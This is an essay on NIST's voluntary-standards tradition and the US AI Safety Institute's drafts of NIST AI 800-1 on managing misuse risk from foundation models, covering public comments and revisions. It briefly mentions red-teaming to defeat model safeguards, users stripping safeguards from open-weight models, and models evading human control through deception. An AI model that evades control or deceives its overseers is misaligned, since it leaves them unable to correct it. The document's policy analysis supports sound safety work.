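# NIST's measurement tradition and the US AI Safety Institute's draft guidance on misuse risk

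## NIST, measurement science and the founding of the institute

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the United States government's measurement laboratory. It belongs to the Department of Commerce, does most of its work on campuses in Maryland and Colorado, and publishes standards and guidelines that companies mostly follow by choice. In November 2023 the Biden administration created a small body inside NIST, here called the institute, to test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and write guidance for the companies that develop it. The institute was named the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name reflects an order of 29 September 2026, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet*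 (2026), in which President Trump replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Federal agencies now use the new term for the same systems, and it implies no particular level of ability.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guideline *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025) advises developers on how to keep people from using powerful models to do deliberate harm. It is voluntary, like nearly everything NIST writes for industry.

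### A laboratory without a police force

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, for commercial reasons. NIST describes the country's measurement infrastructure at the time as second-rate, behind that of the United Kingdom and Germany, and a major handicap to American industry. In 1988 Congress gave the bureau its present name and a wider job. *Guidelines for Evaluating and Expressing the Uncertainty of NIST Measurement Results* (Taylor and Kuyatt, 1993) quotes the new purpose, which was to help industry develop the technology it needs for better products and more modern manufacturing. NIST's published mission statement (NIST, 2009) similarly names innovation, industrial competitiveness, economic security and quality of life. It does not list public safety, though much of NIST's work contributes to it.

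IEEE's *NIST* explains that NIST is a non-regulatory agency and does not enforce mandatory standards on industry. It cannot license an AI developer, fine one, or stop a release. It can offer a trustworthy way of measuring something, and peanut butter is a good example of why this is more useful than it may sound.

A law Congress passed in 1990 requires nutritional values on packaged food, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces it. Manufacturers get these values by testing their products, but the tests can be wrong. To help manufacturers check their tests, NIST sells about 1,300 standard reference materials, whose properties its scientists have carefully established. A peanut butter manufacturer, for example, can run its own test on NIST's peanut butter. According to NIST, a result that differs from its own means something is wrong with the test, and the company adjusts the test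 before labelling its own jars.

NIST's certificate for its jars of peanut butter, *Standard Reference Material 2387 Peanut Butter*, gives the fat content as 51.6 ± 1.4 grams per 100 grams. NIST's chemists extracted the fat from one-gram portions with a mixture of hexane and acetone under pressure, evaporated the solvent, dried the residue until its mass stopped changing, and weighed it. Outside laboratories also measured the fat. Thirteen took part in the wider exercise, including Campbell Soup, Kraft and the Department of Agriculture. NIST averaged the outside laboratories' mean with its own to get the figure on the certificate.

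The quantity that a measurement is meant to determine is called the measurand. Here it is the mass of *extractable* fat, meaning whatever the solvent pulls out. The same certificate gives a second figure for fat, 49.8 ± 1.9 grams, which comes from measuring the individual fatty acids and adding them up as triglycerides, the main chemical form of fat. Neither figure is a mistake. The two procedures measure slightly different things, because a solvent also dissolves some substances that are not triglycerides. Better scales cannot settle which figure is "the fat in peanut butter", because that is a question of validity, which is whether a test measures what people say it measures. US labelling rules settle the matter by defining total fat as fatty acids expressed as triglycerides, but NIST has less confidence in that figure. The extractable-fat number is a "certified" value, for which the chemists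 have accounted for every source of bias they know or suspect. The other is a "reference" value, a best estimate that does not meet that standard.

The ± 1.4 is the uncertainty. It means that the true value lies between 50.2 and 53.0 grams with about 95 percent confidence. Uncertainty is a different thing from error. Error is the result minus the true value, and since nobody knows the true value, nobody knows the error either; but one can still work out how far off the result might plausibly be. NIST (1994) sets out how. When the inputs to a measurement are uncorrelated, their uncertainties combine as

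$$u_c^2 = \sum_i \left[c_i\,u(x_i)\right]^2$$

where $u(x_i)$ is the standard uncertainty of each input (an estimated standard deviation) and $c_i$ is how strongly the result responds to that input. A reported range is usually $U = k\,u_c$ with $k = 2$. For the peanut butter $U$ is 1.4, so the standard uncertainty is 0.7. Part of it is an allowance of about one percent because the jars are not perfectly alike.

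Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same person measures the same thing with the same instrument in the same place over a short time. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when some of those conditions change. A laboratory with a badly calibrated balance can have high repeatability even though every result is wrong, and the error may go unnoticed until a second laboratory measures the same thing.

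### The same ideas applied to AI

Little of this discipline has reached AI testing. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post on CAISI's research blog, Keller, Steed and Bergman observe that in many evaluations, the evaluators do not state precisely what they have measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid. Their example is a claim about "mathematical reasoning" that rests on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The benchmark measures accuracy on a particular set of maths problems, which may or may not be the same as mathematical reasoning, much as extractable fat may or may not be the fat on the label. Keller and colleagues also point to results without error bars, scores without a human baseline, and results that evaluators stretch well beyond the test setting. They ask how much a score depends on the wording of the prompt, which is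 a question about reproducibility.

The post lists open questions with hardly any answers, even though the institute had already released two drafts on measuring misuse risk. This suggests that the field is still young.

Benchmarks are the nearest thing AI testing has to reference materials, but they may not stay useful once published. Food chemists do not have this problem, because publishing the fat content of a jar of peanut butter does not change the peanut butter. A benchmark's questions and answers, however, may end up in the data developers use to train their next models, and a high score is then weaker evidence of ability. Keller and colleagues list this overlap between training and test material among the problems still to be solved.

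### How NIST writes a guideline

NIST publishes an initial public draft and invites comments from anyone. Staff read the comments and revise the draft. If the changes are large, they may publish a second public draft for further comment before issuing the final version. The "2pd" in "NIST AI 800-1 2pd", the label on the 2025 text, stands for "second public draft". People sent comments by email, and the public could obtain them under the Freedom of Information Act.

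NIST's cryptographers give the fullest account of the procedure. NIST's *Publication Decision Options* distinguishes two kinds of document. Federal Information Processing Standards are binding on federal agencies, and NIST must announce draft revisions in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. Special Publications are guidelines, and NIST simply posts the drafts for comment. Either kind goes through at least one comment period when it needs significant changes. The cryptographers' own rulebook, NISTIR 7977, also went through public comment. NIST released a second draft in January 2015 with revisions from the first round, asked for comments by March, and later issued the final text. NIST wrote the rulebook in response to 2013 press reports suggesting that the National Security Agency had planted a weakness in a random-number generator that NIST had standardised. NIST needed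 to show that outsiders could see how it reached its decisions.

Nobody votes on a NIST guideline, and NIST need not adopt any comment it receives. The guideline's authority comes from the quality of its text and from critics having had a chance to comment. The process is weakest at the last step, because NIST has no obligation to finish a guideline that no law requires, and a draft can stay a draft indefinitely.

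### How a voluntary text gains force

NIST cannot make its guidelines binding, but other people can, and often do.

The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 directed NIST to write security standards for the government's civilian systems. NIST produced a short binding standard on minimum security, which requires agencies to use a long catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53. NIST says it put the detail in guidelines because they were easier to revise as technology changed. The catalogue became one of NIST's most popular security publications, with about 400,000 downloads a year, and many organisations outside government use it voluntarily.

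Procurement contracts can make NIST guidelines binding on companies over which NIST has no authority. The Defense Department's contracts, for example, require suppliers who handle certain sensitive information to follow another NIST guideline, Special Publication 800-171.

NIST's guidance can acquire legal weight, as its Cybersecurity Framework did. NIST wrote the framework at President Obama's request and published it in 2014 as a voluntary guide for operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks. In 2017 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use it. In 2018 Ohio passed a law that gives companies a defence against some data-breach lawsuits if their security programme conforms to NIST's framework or another recognised one, though it doesn't require them to adopt any.

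The AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 follows the same model. Congress had asked for it in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. It sorts an organisation's work on AI risk into four functions:

- *Govern*: decide who is responsible for risk and by what rules.
- *Map*: establish what the system is for, where people will use it, and whom it could harm.
- *Measure*: assess the risks, with numbers where possible.
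- *Manage*: decide what to do about them, and in what order.

The framework is general enough to fit a bank's credit-scoring model as well as a chatbot, so it gives little guidance on how to measure any particular danger. Lawmakers still took it up quickly. Colorado's 2024 act on high-risk AI systems, as passed, let a company cite its compliance with the framework as part of a defence.

In all these cases the obligation to comply came from a legislature, a president or a customer, and in nearly all of them NIST had a finished document for others to cite. People can follow a draft, but it is poorly suited to a contract because the next version may differ.

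### The founding of the institute

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days, until late July 2024, to establish guidelines that would let developers run red-teaming tests, which are structured attempts to make a system fail or to defeat its protections. The U.S. AI Safety Institute quotes the order as including guidelines for "assessing and managing the safety, security, and trustworthiness of dual-use foundation models" in this work.

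Another section of the order required companies developing such models to report the results of their red-team tests to the government, and it specified tests based on NIST's guidance. Following the guidance would have been voluntary, but reporting the results would have been compulsory. This link between the guidance and the reporting requirement ended in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order.

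Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute two days after Biden signed his executive order on AI, during a visit to London for the first international summit on AI safety. In February 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly, an economic adviser at the White House, as its director. Elham Tabassi, who had led NIST's work on the AI Risk Management Framework, became chief technology officer. In April Paul Christiano joined as head of AI safety. He had been a researcher at OpenAI and had founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that ran some of the earliest tests of language models for dangerous abilities.

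The institute was short of money. An online profile, *US AI Safety Institute*, puts its initial budget at $10 million, less than one percent of what NIST receives in a year. Britain had started its counterpart with £100 million. Outsiders could in principle fill some of the gap. NIST set up a consortium of companies, universities and civil society groups, whose members each sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside organisation do joint research. The consortium had more than 200 members when it began in February 2024, and the profile counts more than 280. A large membership is useful for gathering comments, but less obviously so for running a sensitive test of what information a model can give about pathogens, which requires cleared experts and access to the model. The institute signed separate access agreements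 with the developers Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024.

Biden issued a second mandate on 24 October 2024, in a national security memorandum on AI. This time he named the institute, directing it to issue guidance for developers on how to test, evaluate and manage the risks of dual-use foundation models. He also made it the government's main point of contact with AI companies for voluntary testing. The institute has since been renamed but keeps that role. NIST (2025) described the role in nearly the same words when it announced the change to CAISI, which stayed within NIST. The institute's current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also describes it this way and still refers to voluntary agreements and voluntary standards.

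Both of the institute's instructions to write guidance came from the president. Congress had funded the institute but had passed no law establishing it or telling it what to produce, whereas the AI Risk Management Framework had a statutory basis.

### What the guideline is about

The draft takes its definition of a *dual-use foundation model* from Executive Order 14110. Such a model is trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and is useful in many contexts. It must also perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order's examples are helping non-experts make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

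This definition depends on a model's underlying abilities, so it includes models whose developers have trained them to refuse dangerous requests. It also requires a model to be large, so it leaves out small specialised models, even one that designs proteins and could be dangerous if misused. The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledges this in a footnote.

*Misuse risk* is the risk that someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm. As elsewhere at NIST, risk combines the probability of a harm with its size. The draft does not cover accidents. It also mostly excludes the order's third example, models escaping human control, because no one is misusing a model that escapes on its own.

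The draft then narrows the subject once more, to *marginal risk*: the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. If a search engine gives a would-be poisoner the same recipe just as easily, the model's contribution is close to zero, however alarming the recipe looks on the screen. This is a sensible thing to care about and an awkward thing to measure, because it is a difference between two quantities,

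$$\Delta R = R_{\text{with model}} - R_{\text{without model}}$$

and both are uncertain. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that experts put the yearly chance of a certain attack at 2 percent without the model and 2.5 percent with it, and that each estimate has a standard uncertainty of one percentage point. If the two estimates are independent, the difference is half a point with an uncertainty of 1.4 points. That is compatible with a large increase, and also with none. Errors that the two estimates share cancel out, which is a good reason to prefer an experiment that gives similar people the same task with and without the model. But such an experiment measures success at a task. Somebody still has to get from there to the probability of an attack.

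In 1979 NIST, then the National Bureau of Standards, published a method for assessing risks to government computer centres, based on the work of Robert Courtney of IBM. The user estimated how often each bad outcome would occur and what it would cost. Because there was little data on either, the method asked only for orders of magnitude. According to NIST, users missed this point, entered figures that were far too exact, and read more precision into the results than the inputs could justify. In the following years the bureau looked for a risk management method that it could make a standard, but found that users were unhappy with all the available methods and concluded that it was too early to choose one.

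## The first draft of July 2024, the comments on it and the changes made

NIST released the first draft of NIST AI 800-1 on 26 July 2024, the deadline set by Executive Order 14110. *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin, gives 9 September as the last day for comments, about six weeks later. The second draft followed in January 2025. Both drafts have seven objectives divided into practices, but the institute rewrote most of the practices for the second. The comments explain some of the rewriting, though less than several commenters have suggested.

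### What the first draft contained

The U.S. AI Safety Institute wrote the draft mainly for the companies that build foundation models, because they largely decide what a model can do, who gets access to it and what safeguards it has. A cloud company that leads a model's release shares their duties. The institute included one paragraph encouraging everyone else, from app developers to auditors, to cooperate. The draft covers possible future harms, such as help with a new biological weapon, and harms that are already happening, such as sexual images of children and intimate images of real people who did not consent. The institute left bias, discrimination and made-up answers to other NIST documents.

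Before giving advice, the institute spent two pages explaining why misuse risk is hard to measure. A general-purpose model has uses that its developer never considered. Its score on one task may poorly predict its performance on another, even a similar one, and a low-cost benchmark can suggest a risk that a more realistic test does not confirm. More data and computing power often improve a model, but developers cannot predict precisely how they will affect a given risk. An attack may also require equipment, materials and a means of delivery as well as knowledge. Methods for testing safeguards are new. Experts on weapons are scarce, and some of what they know is secret. Evaluators cannot fully imitate attackers, who may have more time, and some imitations would be dangerous or unethical.

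The seven objectives, in plain words, are:

1. Anticipate how people might misuse the model.
2. Plan how to manage that risk.
3. Keep thieves from taking the model.
4. Measure the risk.
5. Release the model only once the risk is under control.
6. Watch for misuse after release and respond to it.
7. Be open about the risk and how the company handles it.

The draft lists 21 practices under these objectives. Each has recommendations on how to carry it out well, and all but one also have a list of documents that would show outsiders what the developer did. Practice 4.2, for example, is to use red teams to find out whether attackers could get past a model's safeguards. Its nine recommendations include setting the team's goal in advance, hiring outside experts with no stake in a good result, and comparing the team's skill, time and money with a real attacker's. If the team has less of these than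 an attacker would, the developer can make its task easier, for instance by giving it extra access or splitting the task into pieces. The documents for this practice describe the goal, the team, its strategies, and its results at each level of access to the model. A developer could use a different practice if it explained why the alternative worked at least as well.

The heart of the first draft is a comparison between risk and a limit. For each threat profile, which describes who might misuse the model and how harm would follow, the developer sets a level of risk that it considers unacceptable, after weighing the model's benefits. Before building a more capable model, it estimates what the model will be able to do and how likely someone is to steal it. If the resulting risk is above the limit, it should change its plans or stop. It makes the comparison again before each release, preferably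 with a margin of safety. In symbols, a release should go ahead only if, for every threat profile $i$,

$$\hat{R}_i + m_i \le T_i$$

where $\hat{R}_i$ is the estimated risk, $m_i$ the margin and $T_i$ the limit. Each company chooses its own $T_i$, so two careful companies could reach opposite decisions about identical models. The bigger problem is $\hat{R}_i$. The institute gave no method for calculating it, and had just spent two pages explaining why nobody could do so reliably. NIST's users had run into much the same trouble with its 1979 method for computer centres.

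### What the commenters asked for

The institute received comments from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Several organisations published their comments. They largely agreed that the science of measuring misuse was immature but disagreed about how the institute should respond.

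The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body with nearly 400 member companies, pointed out that many of the practices had no technical guidance or formal standard (SIIA, 2024). It asked the institute to supply such guidance where it could and to label the remaining practices "aspirational". This would have been honest, and it would have shown companies which parts of the guideline they could carry out immediately. But the science tends to be weakest where the potential harm is greatest, so some of the most important practices would have been labeled aspirational, and a busy company might have taken that as permission to skip them.

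Five researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford, started from the same weakness. Schuett, Williams, Buhl and colleagues (2024), writing in a personal capacity, argued that risk estimates were too unreliable for deciding whether a company should release a model, and proposed *capability thresholds* instead. A developer decides in advance which abilities would be dangerous and which safeguards each would require, then releases the model only if it lacks the ability or has the safeguards. For example, a company might decide that it will release a model that helps novices pass a certain laboratory test only if the model has strong filters. It can then run the test and check the filters without estimating the yearly probability of an attack. Somebody still has to judge how the test relates to real harm, but they do so once, in writing, before there is a finished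 product to sell. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already worked in roughly this way.

Schuett and colleagues also wanted developers to write a *safety case* for the most capable models, those trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear power and aviation have used safety cases for years. Schuett and colleagues would have let developers of less capable models do less, because more capable models generally pose higher risks. They also asked the institute to clarify which models the guideline covers. They estimated that companies had already released at least 180 models that fit the definition's size and training method, few if any of which posed a serious risk.

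METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, responded to the draft with suggestions on robust safeguards and on capability elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model being tested. METR's *Sitemap* (2024) lists the response, and PulseAugur's *METR suggests NIST expand guidance on AI misuse risk for foundation models* reproduces METR's one-line description of it. Researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI argued for elicitation at length. A low score may mean that the model cannot do the task, or only that the evaluators prompted it badly. Stanford HAI (2024) cited an experiment in which changes to the format of a prompt alone moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Developers should therefore treat a test result as a lower bound on what the model can do. This matters a great deal for misuse, because attackers can keep looking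 for a better prompt long after the evaluation ends.

SIIA had reason to care about the guideline's wording even though the guideline was voluntary. Legislators had begun to write NIST's guidance into law, as Colorado had with the AI Risk Management Framework, and a regulator might one day require companies to follow each of the practices. The worry was reasonable, since a month after the comment period closed, METR (2024) asked the Bureau of Industry and Security, another Commerce Department agency, to refer to the guideline in the reporting requirements it was proposing for AI developers. METR presumably saw this kind of use as a benefit of the guideline.

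The first draft asked developers to describe each evaluation in enough detail for others to reproduce it. The Stanford researchers thought this too vague, and noted that only three of 14 major developers had run externally reproducible tests for intentional harm. They wanted the institute to specify what a description must contain, and wanted developers to release code and data. The Frontier Model Forum (2024), a nonprofit that the leading AI developers support, warned that publishing the details could help attackers and would let test questions leak into future training data. It suggested publishing some of the questions and withholding the rest. The Stanford researchers also accepted partial release where a company had secrets to protect, so the two positions partly overlap.

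Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change, divided the commenters more sharply. SIIA argued that Objective 5 would be extremely difficult for any developer and perhaps impossible for developers of open models, who cannot control what people do with a model after downloading it. It feared that everyone would take "managed" risk to mean zero risk. The Stanford researchers asked the institute to state that its advice should not discourage open release unless there was evidence of marginal risk. Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that open models benefit research and outside scrutiny, but pointed out that users can remove the safeguards and that developers cannot recall a model once it is public. They wanted developers to assess such models more thoroughly before release, and not to openly release any model more capable than all existing ones. Open release does deserve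 more evidence than a reversible decision would, but this argument applies to models that add something dangerous, and the Stanford proposal already made an exception for those.

In *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Omaar (2024) of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank in Washington, asked the institute to separate predictable risks, such as those of a model for drug development, from risks that depend on context, such as those of a chatbot. A developer can list most of the dangers of a chemistry tool in advance, but the dangers of a chatbot depend largely on who is using it and for what. She also asked for guidance on systems of several AI agents, in which misuse can spread from one agent to the next, and for a mechanism to report incidents after release. Schuett and colleagues explained that agents are hard to monitor because they act on the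 world with little instruction, so the evidence of misuse may lie in what they change and not in what they write. When agents interact, the outputs of any single one may look innocent.

### What changed in the second draft

NIST released the second draft on 15 January 2025 and listed five main changes. It had added an appendix on ways of measuring misuse risk, added two more on particular dangers, put more stress on marginal risk, adapted the text to open models, and widened it to cover the whole supply chain. The table includes these and some changes that NIST did not list. Its last column shows who had asked for something similar, but not whose comment caused the change.

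| Subject | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 | Who had asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring misuse | Recommendations only | Recommendations and an appendix on types of test | SIIA wanted technical guidance for every practice |
| Chemical, biological and cyber risk | Examples of threats | One appendix on chemical and biological risk, one on cyber risk | Frontier Model Forum wanted more on expertise in such fields |
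| Marginal risk | Comparison with existing tools, without the term | The term appears in the scope and in Practice 1.3 | Frontier Model Forum, SIIA, Stanford HAI |
| Open models | Consider when public release of the weights is appropriate | "Release the model in stages" | SIIA, Stanford HAI and Omaar for allowances; Schuett and colleagues for more caution |
| Supply chain | Short passage in the scope | Section on eight groups | SIIA, Stanford HAI, Schuett and colleagues |
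| Deciding what is acceptable | A risk threshold for each threat profile | Safeguards matched to expected capabilities | Schuett and colleagues wanted capability thresholds |
| Objective 3 | "Manage the risks of model theft" | "Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary)" | None of these commenters |
| If risk is too high before release | Deployment "modified, delayed, or canceled" | Deployment "modified or delayed" | None in these terms; SIIA thought the objective too demanding |

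The Stanford researchers had asked the U.S. AI Safety Institute to say what a reproducible description of a test should contain, and offered five examples. In the second draft, the institute asks developers to describe their methods for "data collection, preprocessing, prompts, inference parameters, and evaluator models". These are the same five items in the same order, which is unlikely to be a coincidence and is the clearest evidence that a particular comment influenced the draft. Schuett and colleagues proposed adding physical security to Practice 2.2, and the new Practice 2.2 includes it. This is weaker evidence of influence, because they had taken the idea from a G7 code of conduct that the institute could have consulted directly.

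Commenters have claimed more than this. The AI Alliance, a coalition founded by IBM and Meta to promote open AI, announced that NIST had "adopted many of our recommendations" but did not name them. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) makes a more careful claim, welcoming changes "aligned with our earlier feedback", such as more detail on timing across a model's life. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had similarly recommended, in its response to the first draft, rebuilding all seven objectives around that life, from the assessment before training to the analysis after an incident. The AI Safety Institute kept its seven objectives and added a diagram showing where each one falls in the model's life.

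The appendices on chemical, biological and cyber risk were probably less a response to the comments. The Federal Register notice for the second draft, carried by FR Tracker, mentions changes based on public comment "as well as" the two new appendices. The national security memorandum of October 2024, which the institute cited in its new introduction, was another reason to write them. The institute also widened the stated concern from public safety to "public safety or national security".

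#### Marginal risk and its baseline

In the first draft, the institute asked developers to estimate how much a model would help an attacker compared with other models and digital tools. The Frontier Model Forum noticed that the draft "stops short" of calling this marginal risk and asked whether the institute meant marginal risk. The second draft confirms that it did and also uses the term to define the guideline's scope, which is the "additional or novel" risk that a model introduces.

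Much then depends on the baseline. The institute counts existing models among the tools an attacker already has, in both drafts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five successive models raises the yearly chance of some attack by 0.3 percentage points over the one before. Then

$$R_5 - R_0 = \sum_{k=1}^{5}\left(R_k - R_{k-1}\right) = 1.5 \text{ points}$$

and yet no developer ever reports a marginal risk above 0.3. If the earlier models are open and already on people's computers, this is the right way to count, because holding back the fifth model can prevent only the last 0.3 points. It is less convincing when a company could still withdraw or restrict the earlier models. Neither draft fixes a date for the baseline, and the Frontier Model Forum, SIIA and the Stanford researchers did not ask for one.

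#### Open models, theft and the supply chain

The institute gave each side something on open models. The July table of safeguards told developers to consider when it was appropriate to make a model's weights public. The January table has an entry on releasing a model in stages, for instance by first offering it through an API, which lets customers use the model while the developer keeps the weights. Unlike the July entry, it describes a route to open release, and it includes the pause to gather evidence that a cautious reader would want. The institute also advised open developers to set up a way of hearing about misuse and to work with the websites that host their models. It did not add the sentence the Stanford researchers had requested to protect open release in the absence of marginal risk, and it did not advise developers to keep the most capable models closed.

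The institute added "(If necessary)" to the title of Objective 3 by moving a condition up from the text, since the first draft already limited the objective to cases where preventing theft was necessary to manage misuse risk. The addition therefore seems at most a small concession to open developers, who have no secret weights to steal. The definition of "unauthorized access" is also close to the old definition of "model theft". The advice to compare risk with the company's limit before building a more capable model changed more. It was a separate practice in July, but the January draft reduced it to one of five recommendations under another practice, which cut the number of practices from 21 to 20. A developer should still "adjust or halt" work if the danger of theft is too great.

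The new section on the supply chain covers cloud providers, sites that host models, companies that adapt models or build on them, app stores, outside evaluators, academics, government agencies and the public. Each gets a short paragraph, mostly pointing to the objectives that concern it. This meets SIIA's request that the guideline recognise other actors, and Schuett and colleagues' request that it mention computing providers and invite companies further down the chain to use it. It falls well short of the similar guidance the Stanford researchers had hoped these groups would get. The Center for Democracy & Technology, commenting with the research institute Data & Society, asked more narrowly for advice on how developers should tell the companies that use their models that a safety test may not hold in a new product (CDT, 2024). In the second draft, developers should record the uncertainties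 and limitations of their tests and share information with those companies, but there is no specific advice on explaining this problem.

#### A softer test for release

The institute removed the risk threshold from Practice 2.1. Under the second draft, developers instead list the abilities they expect a model to have and match each to the safeguards it would need. This is close to what Schuett and colleagues meant by a capability threshold, and it means developers don't have to base the whole decision on a number that nobody can estimate well. But the second draft does not require developers to set a capability threshold in advance. The institute kept a company's "risk tolerance" as something to consider and still did not define it, although Schuett and colleagues had complained about the missing definition in the first draft.

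Other wording changed in the same direction. The July draft said a developer should widen access to a model "only when misuse risks are adequately managed", while the January version says it should make its decisions "based on available safeguards and their efficacy". The January version no longer lists cancelling a release as an option, and it advises delaying the development of a dangerous model, where the July draft said it may be right not to develop one at all. The old rule is still implied, since the developer should document why it judged the risk to be within its tolerance, but it is harder to find, and a company under pressure to launch is unlikely to look for it.

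The institute did not adopt the "aspirational" labels SIIA proposed, and it dropped the word from its own definition of an objective, which changed from "an aspirational outcome" in July to "a target outcome" in January. It did concede the underlying point in a footnote, which says that developers may be unable to achieve some objectives fully given the state of the science. It also told developers to take into account that some measurements are immature. This general warning is less useful than SIIA's proposal because it does not say which practices it applies to. The institute also added the word "voluntary" to the opening sentence, which may reassure companies but would not stop a legislature from making the practices compulsory.

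The second draft expanded the reporting of misuse but weakened developers' accountability to outsiders. It provides for reports from the public as well as from employees, and suggests that developers share verified reports with one another. This partly meets the call for incident reporting from Omaar and the Stanford researchers, though the first draft had already recommended sending reports to incident databases, and neither draft creates a central system. Under the July draft, developers were to disclose their risk management to independent recipients who could make failings public. In the January draft, the recipients are mainly other developers and companies in the supply chain, and the purpose is to advance the science. The July draft also required red teams to be independent of the developer, which the January draft reduced to one factor to consider in choosing them. SIIA had warned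 that disclosure could expose companies to lawsuits and help attackers, but it had not asked for either of these changes.

#### Requests that the institute did not meet

The main text of the second draft does not mention safety cases, and it has no stricter tier for models above $10^{26}$ operations. The institute said only that practice may vary with a developer's size and resources. This is an odd measure, since a small company can release a dangerous model. The institute did not ask for reports of near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. It slightly narrowed what developers were to report, from "incidents and hazards" in July to "misuse incidents" in January. It still recommended that companies promise not to sue outside researchers or close their accounts for testing models, but it did not add the right of appeal that the Stanford researchers had proposed.

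The revised draft includes much of what METR and the Stanford researchers wanted on elicitation. The first draft called for "reasonably optimized" systems, but developers should now "maximize model performance" in testing by adjusting prompts, adding software tools or training the model further. The revised draft includes almost none of what Omaar and the GovAI researchers wanted on agents. Its main text has no advice on monitoring agents or on misuse that spreads through several of them, and it does not separate predictable risks from those that depend on context.

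The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI systems more capable than people, accepted the draft's focus on misuse in its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). It also noted the need for later guidance on accidents and on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The second draft excludes accidents in a footnote, as the first did.

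## The second draft's procedure for managing misuse risk

A developer that followed all 20 practices in the second draft would have a written record for each one. The U.S. AI Safety Institute expects companies to repeat the practices, because a developer may need to return to an earlier step after seeing a test result. For example, a company planning a new chatbot might worry that it will help gangs who lock small businesses' files and demand a ransom. All figures in this example are fictional.

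### Forecasting the risk and planning for it

Because a developer cannot test a model before it exists, Objective 1 starts with *proxy models*, deployed models similar enough to the planned one to help forecast its abilities. The institute prefers proxies that many people have used and studied, since these come with evidence of how people misused them and whether their safeguards worked. Less similar models can also be informative. For example, if a weaker model already helps criminals, the developer should prioritize testing the new one for the same risk. If the forecast is uncertain and the model might be dangerous, the developer should consider testing more often during development and preparing extra safeguards. The developer records which proxies it used and how it expects the new model to differ from them.

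The developer writes its *threat profiles* before training begins. Each one describes who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, which of those tasks the model would help with, and what the harm would be. One ability may need several profiles, because a criminal gang and a foreign government would use automated discovery of software flaws in different ways. The developer keeps a list of the profiles, its reasons for thinking the list covers enough, and a plan for adding to it.

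For each profile, the developer then estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The institute accepts numbers or descriptions in words. It wants the developer to consider how many attackers there may be and what motivates them, the tools they already have, the physical barriers in their way, and how well society could defend itself. It gives no formula for combining all this, but Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, use one that fits the list well. They multiply the number of attackers $N$, the attempts $a$ that each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage $H$ from each success. An attempt succeeds only if every step does, so the expected yearly harm is

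$$R = N \times a \times \prod_j p_j \times H$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of completing step $j$ once the earlier steps have succeeded.

In the example, ten gangs each attack twice a year. To succeed, a gang must trick an employee into letting it in (a 20 percent chance), reach the important files (50 percent) and get the victim to pay (50 percent). An attempt therefore succeeds 5 percent of the time, and the 20 attempts produce one success a year on average. If each success does $1 million of damage, the expected harm without the model is $1 million a year. The new model writes more convincing messages, which raises the chance of tricking an employee to 30 percent and the chance that an attempt succeeds to 7.5 percent. Expected harm rises to $1.5 million a year, so the marginal risk is $500,000 a year.

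If the gangs could already trick employees 95 percent of the time, even a model that never failed would raise expected harm by only about 5 percent. A test of how well the model writes deceptive messages would give the same alarming score in both cases, which is why the institute asks about the whole chain.

The institute also wants developers to compare their past predictions with the effects of proxy models, where they have the information. This comparison is one of the most valuable records in the procedure, because it would show whether a company's forecasts are accurate. But the worst attacks are rare, so there may be little to compare for them.

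Under Objective 2, the developer identifies the safeguards that the model's expected abilities would require, and plans the resources and time it will need. It records its criteria, its reasons for thinking the safeguards are adequate, and the concrete steps it will take if later tests show that they are not. Writing down those steps early is useful because a developer can more easily promise a delay before it has a launch date.

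The weak point of the plan is the developer's risk tolerance. The institute sets no threshold and leaves each company to choose its own, perhaps based partly on its legal obligations. It also advises companies to revise their plans when their tolerance changes, for example because expected benefits have increased, but doesn't specify whose benefits count. A company that found its model more profitable than expected could arguably accept more risk from it and still be following the draft.

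NIST took comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025. The Center for Democracy & Technology, in *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, called the draft a marked improvement and welcomed more robust guidance on weighing a model's benefits against its risks. This seems generous, because the practices mention a model's expected benefits only as something that might change the developer's risk tolerance and offer no method for weighing them.

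### Protecting and testing the model

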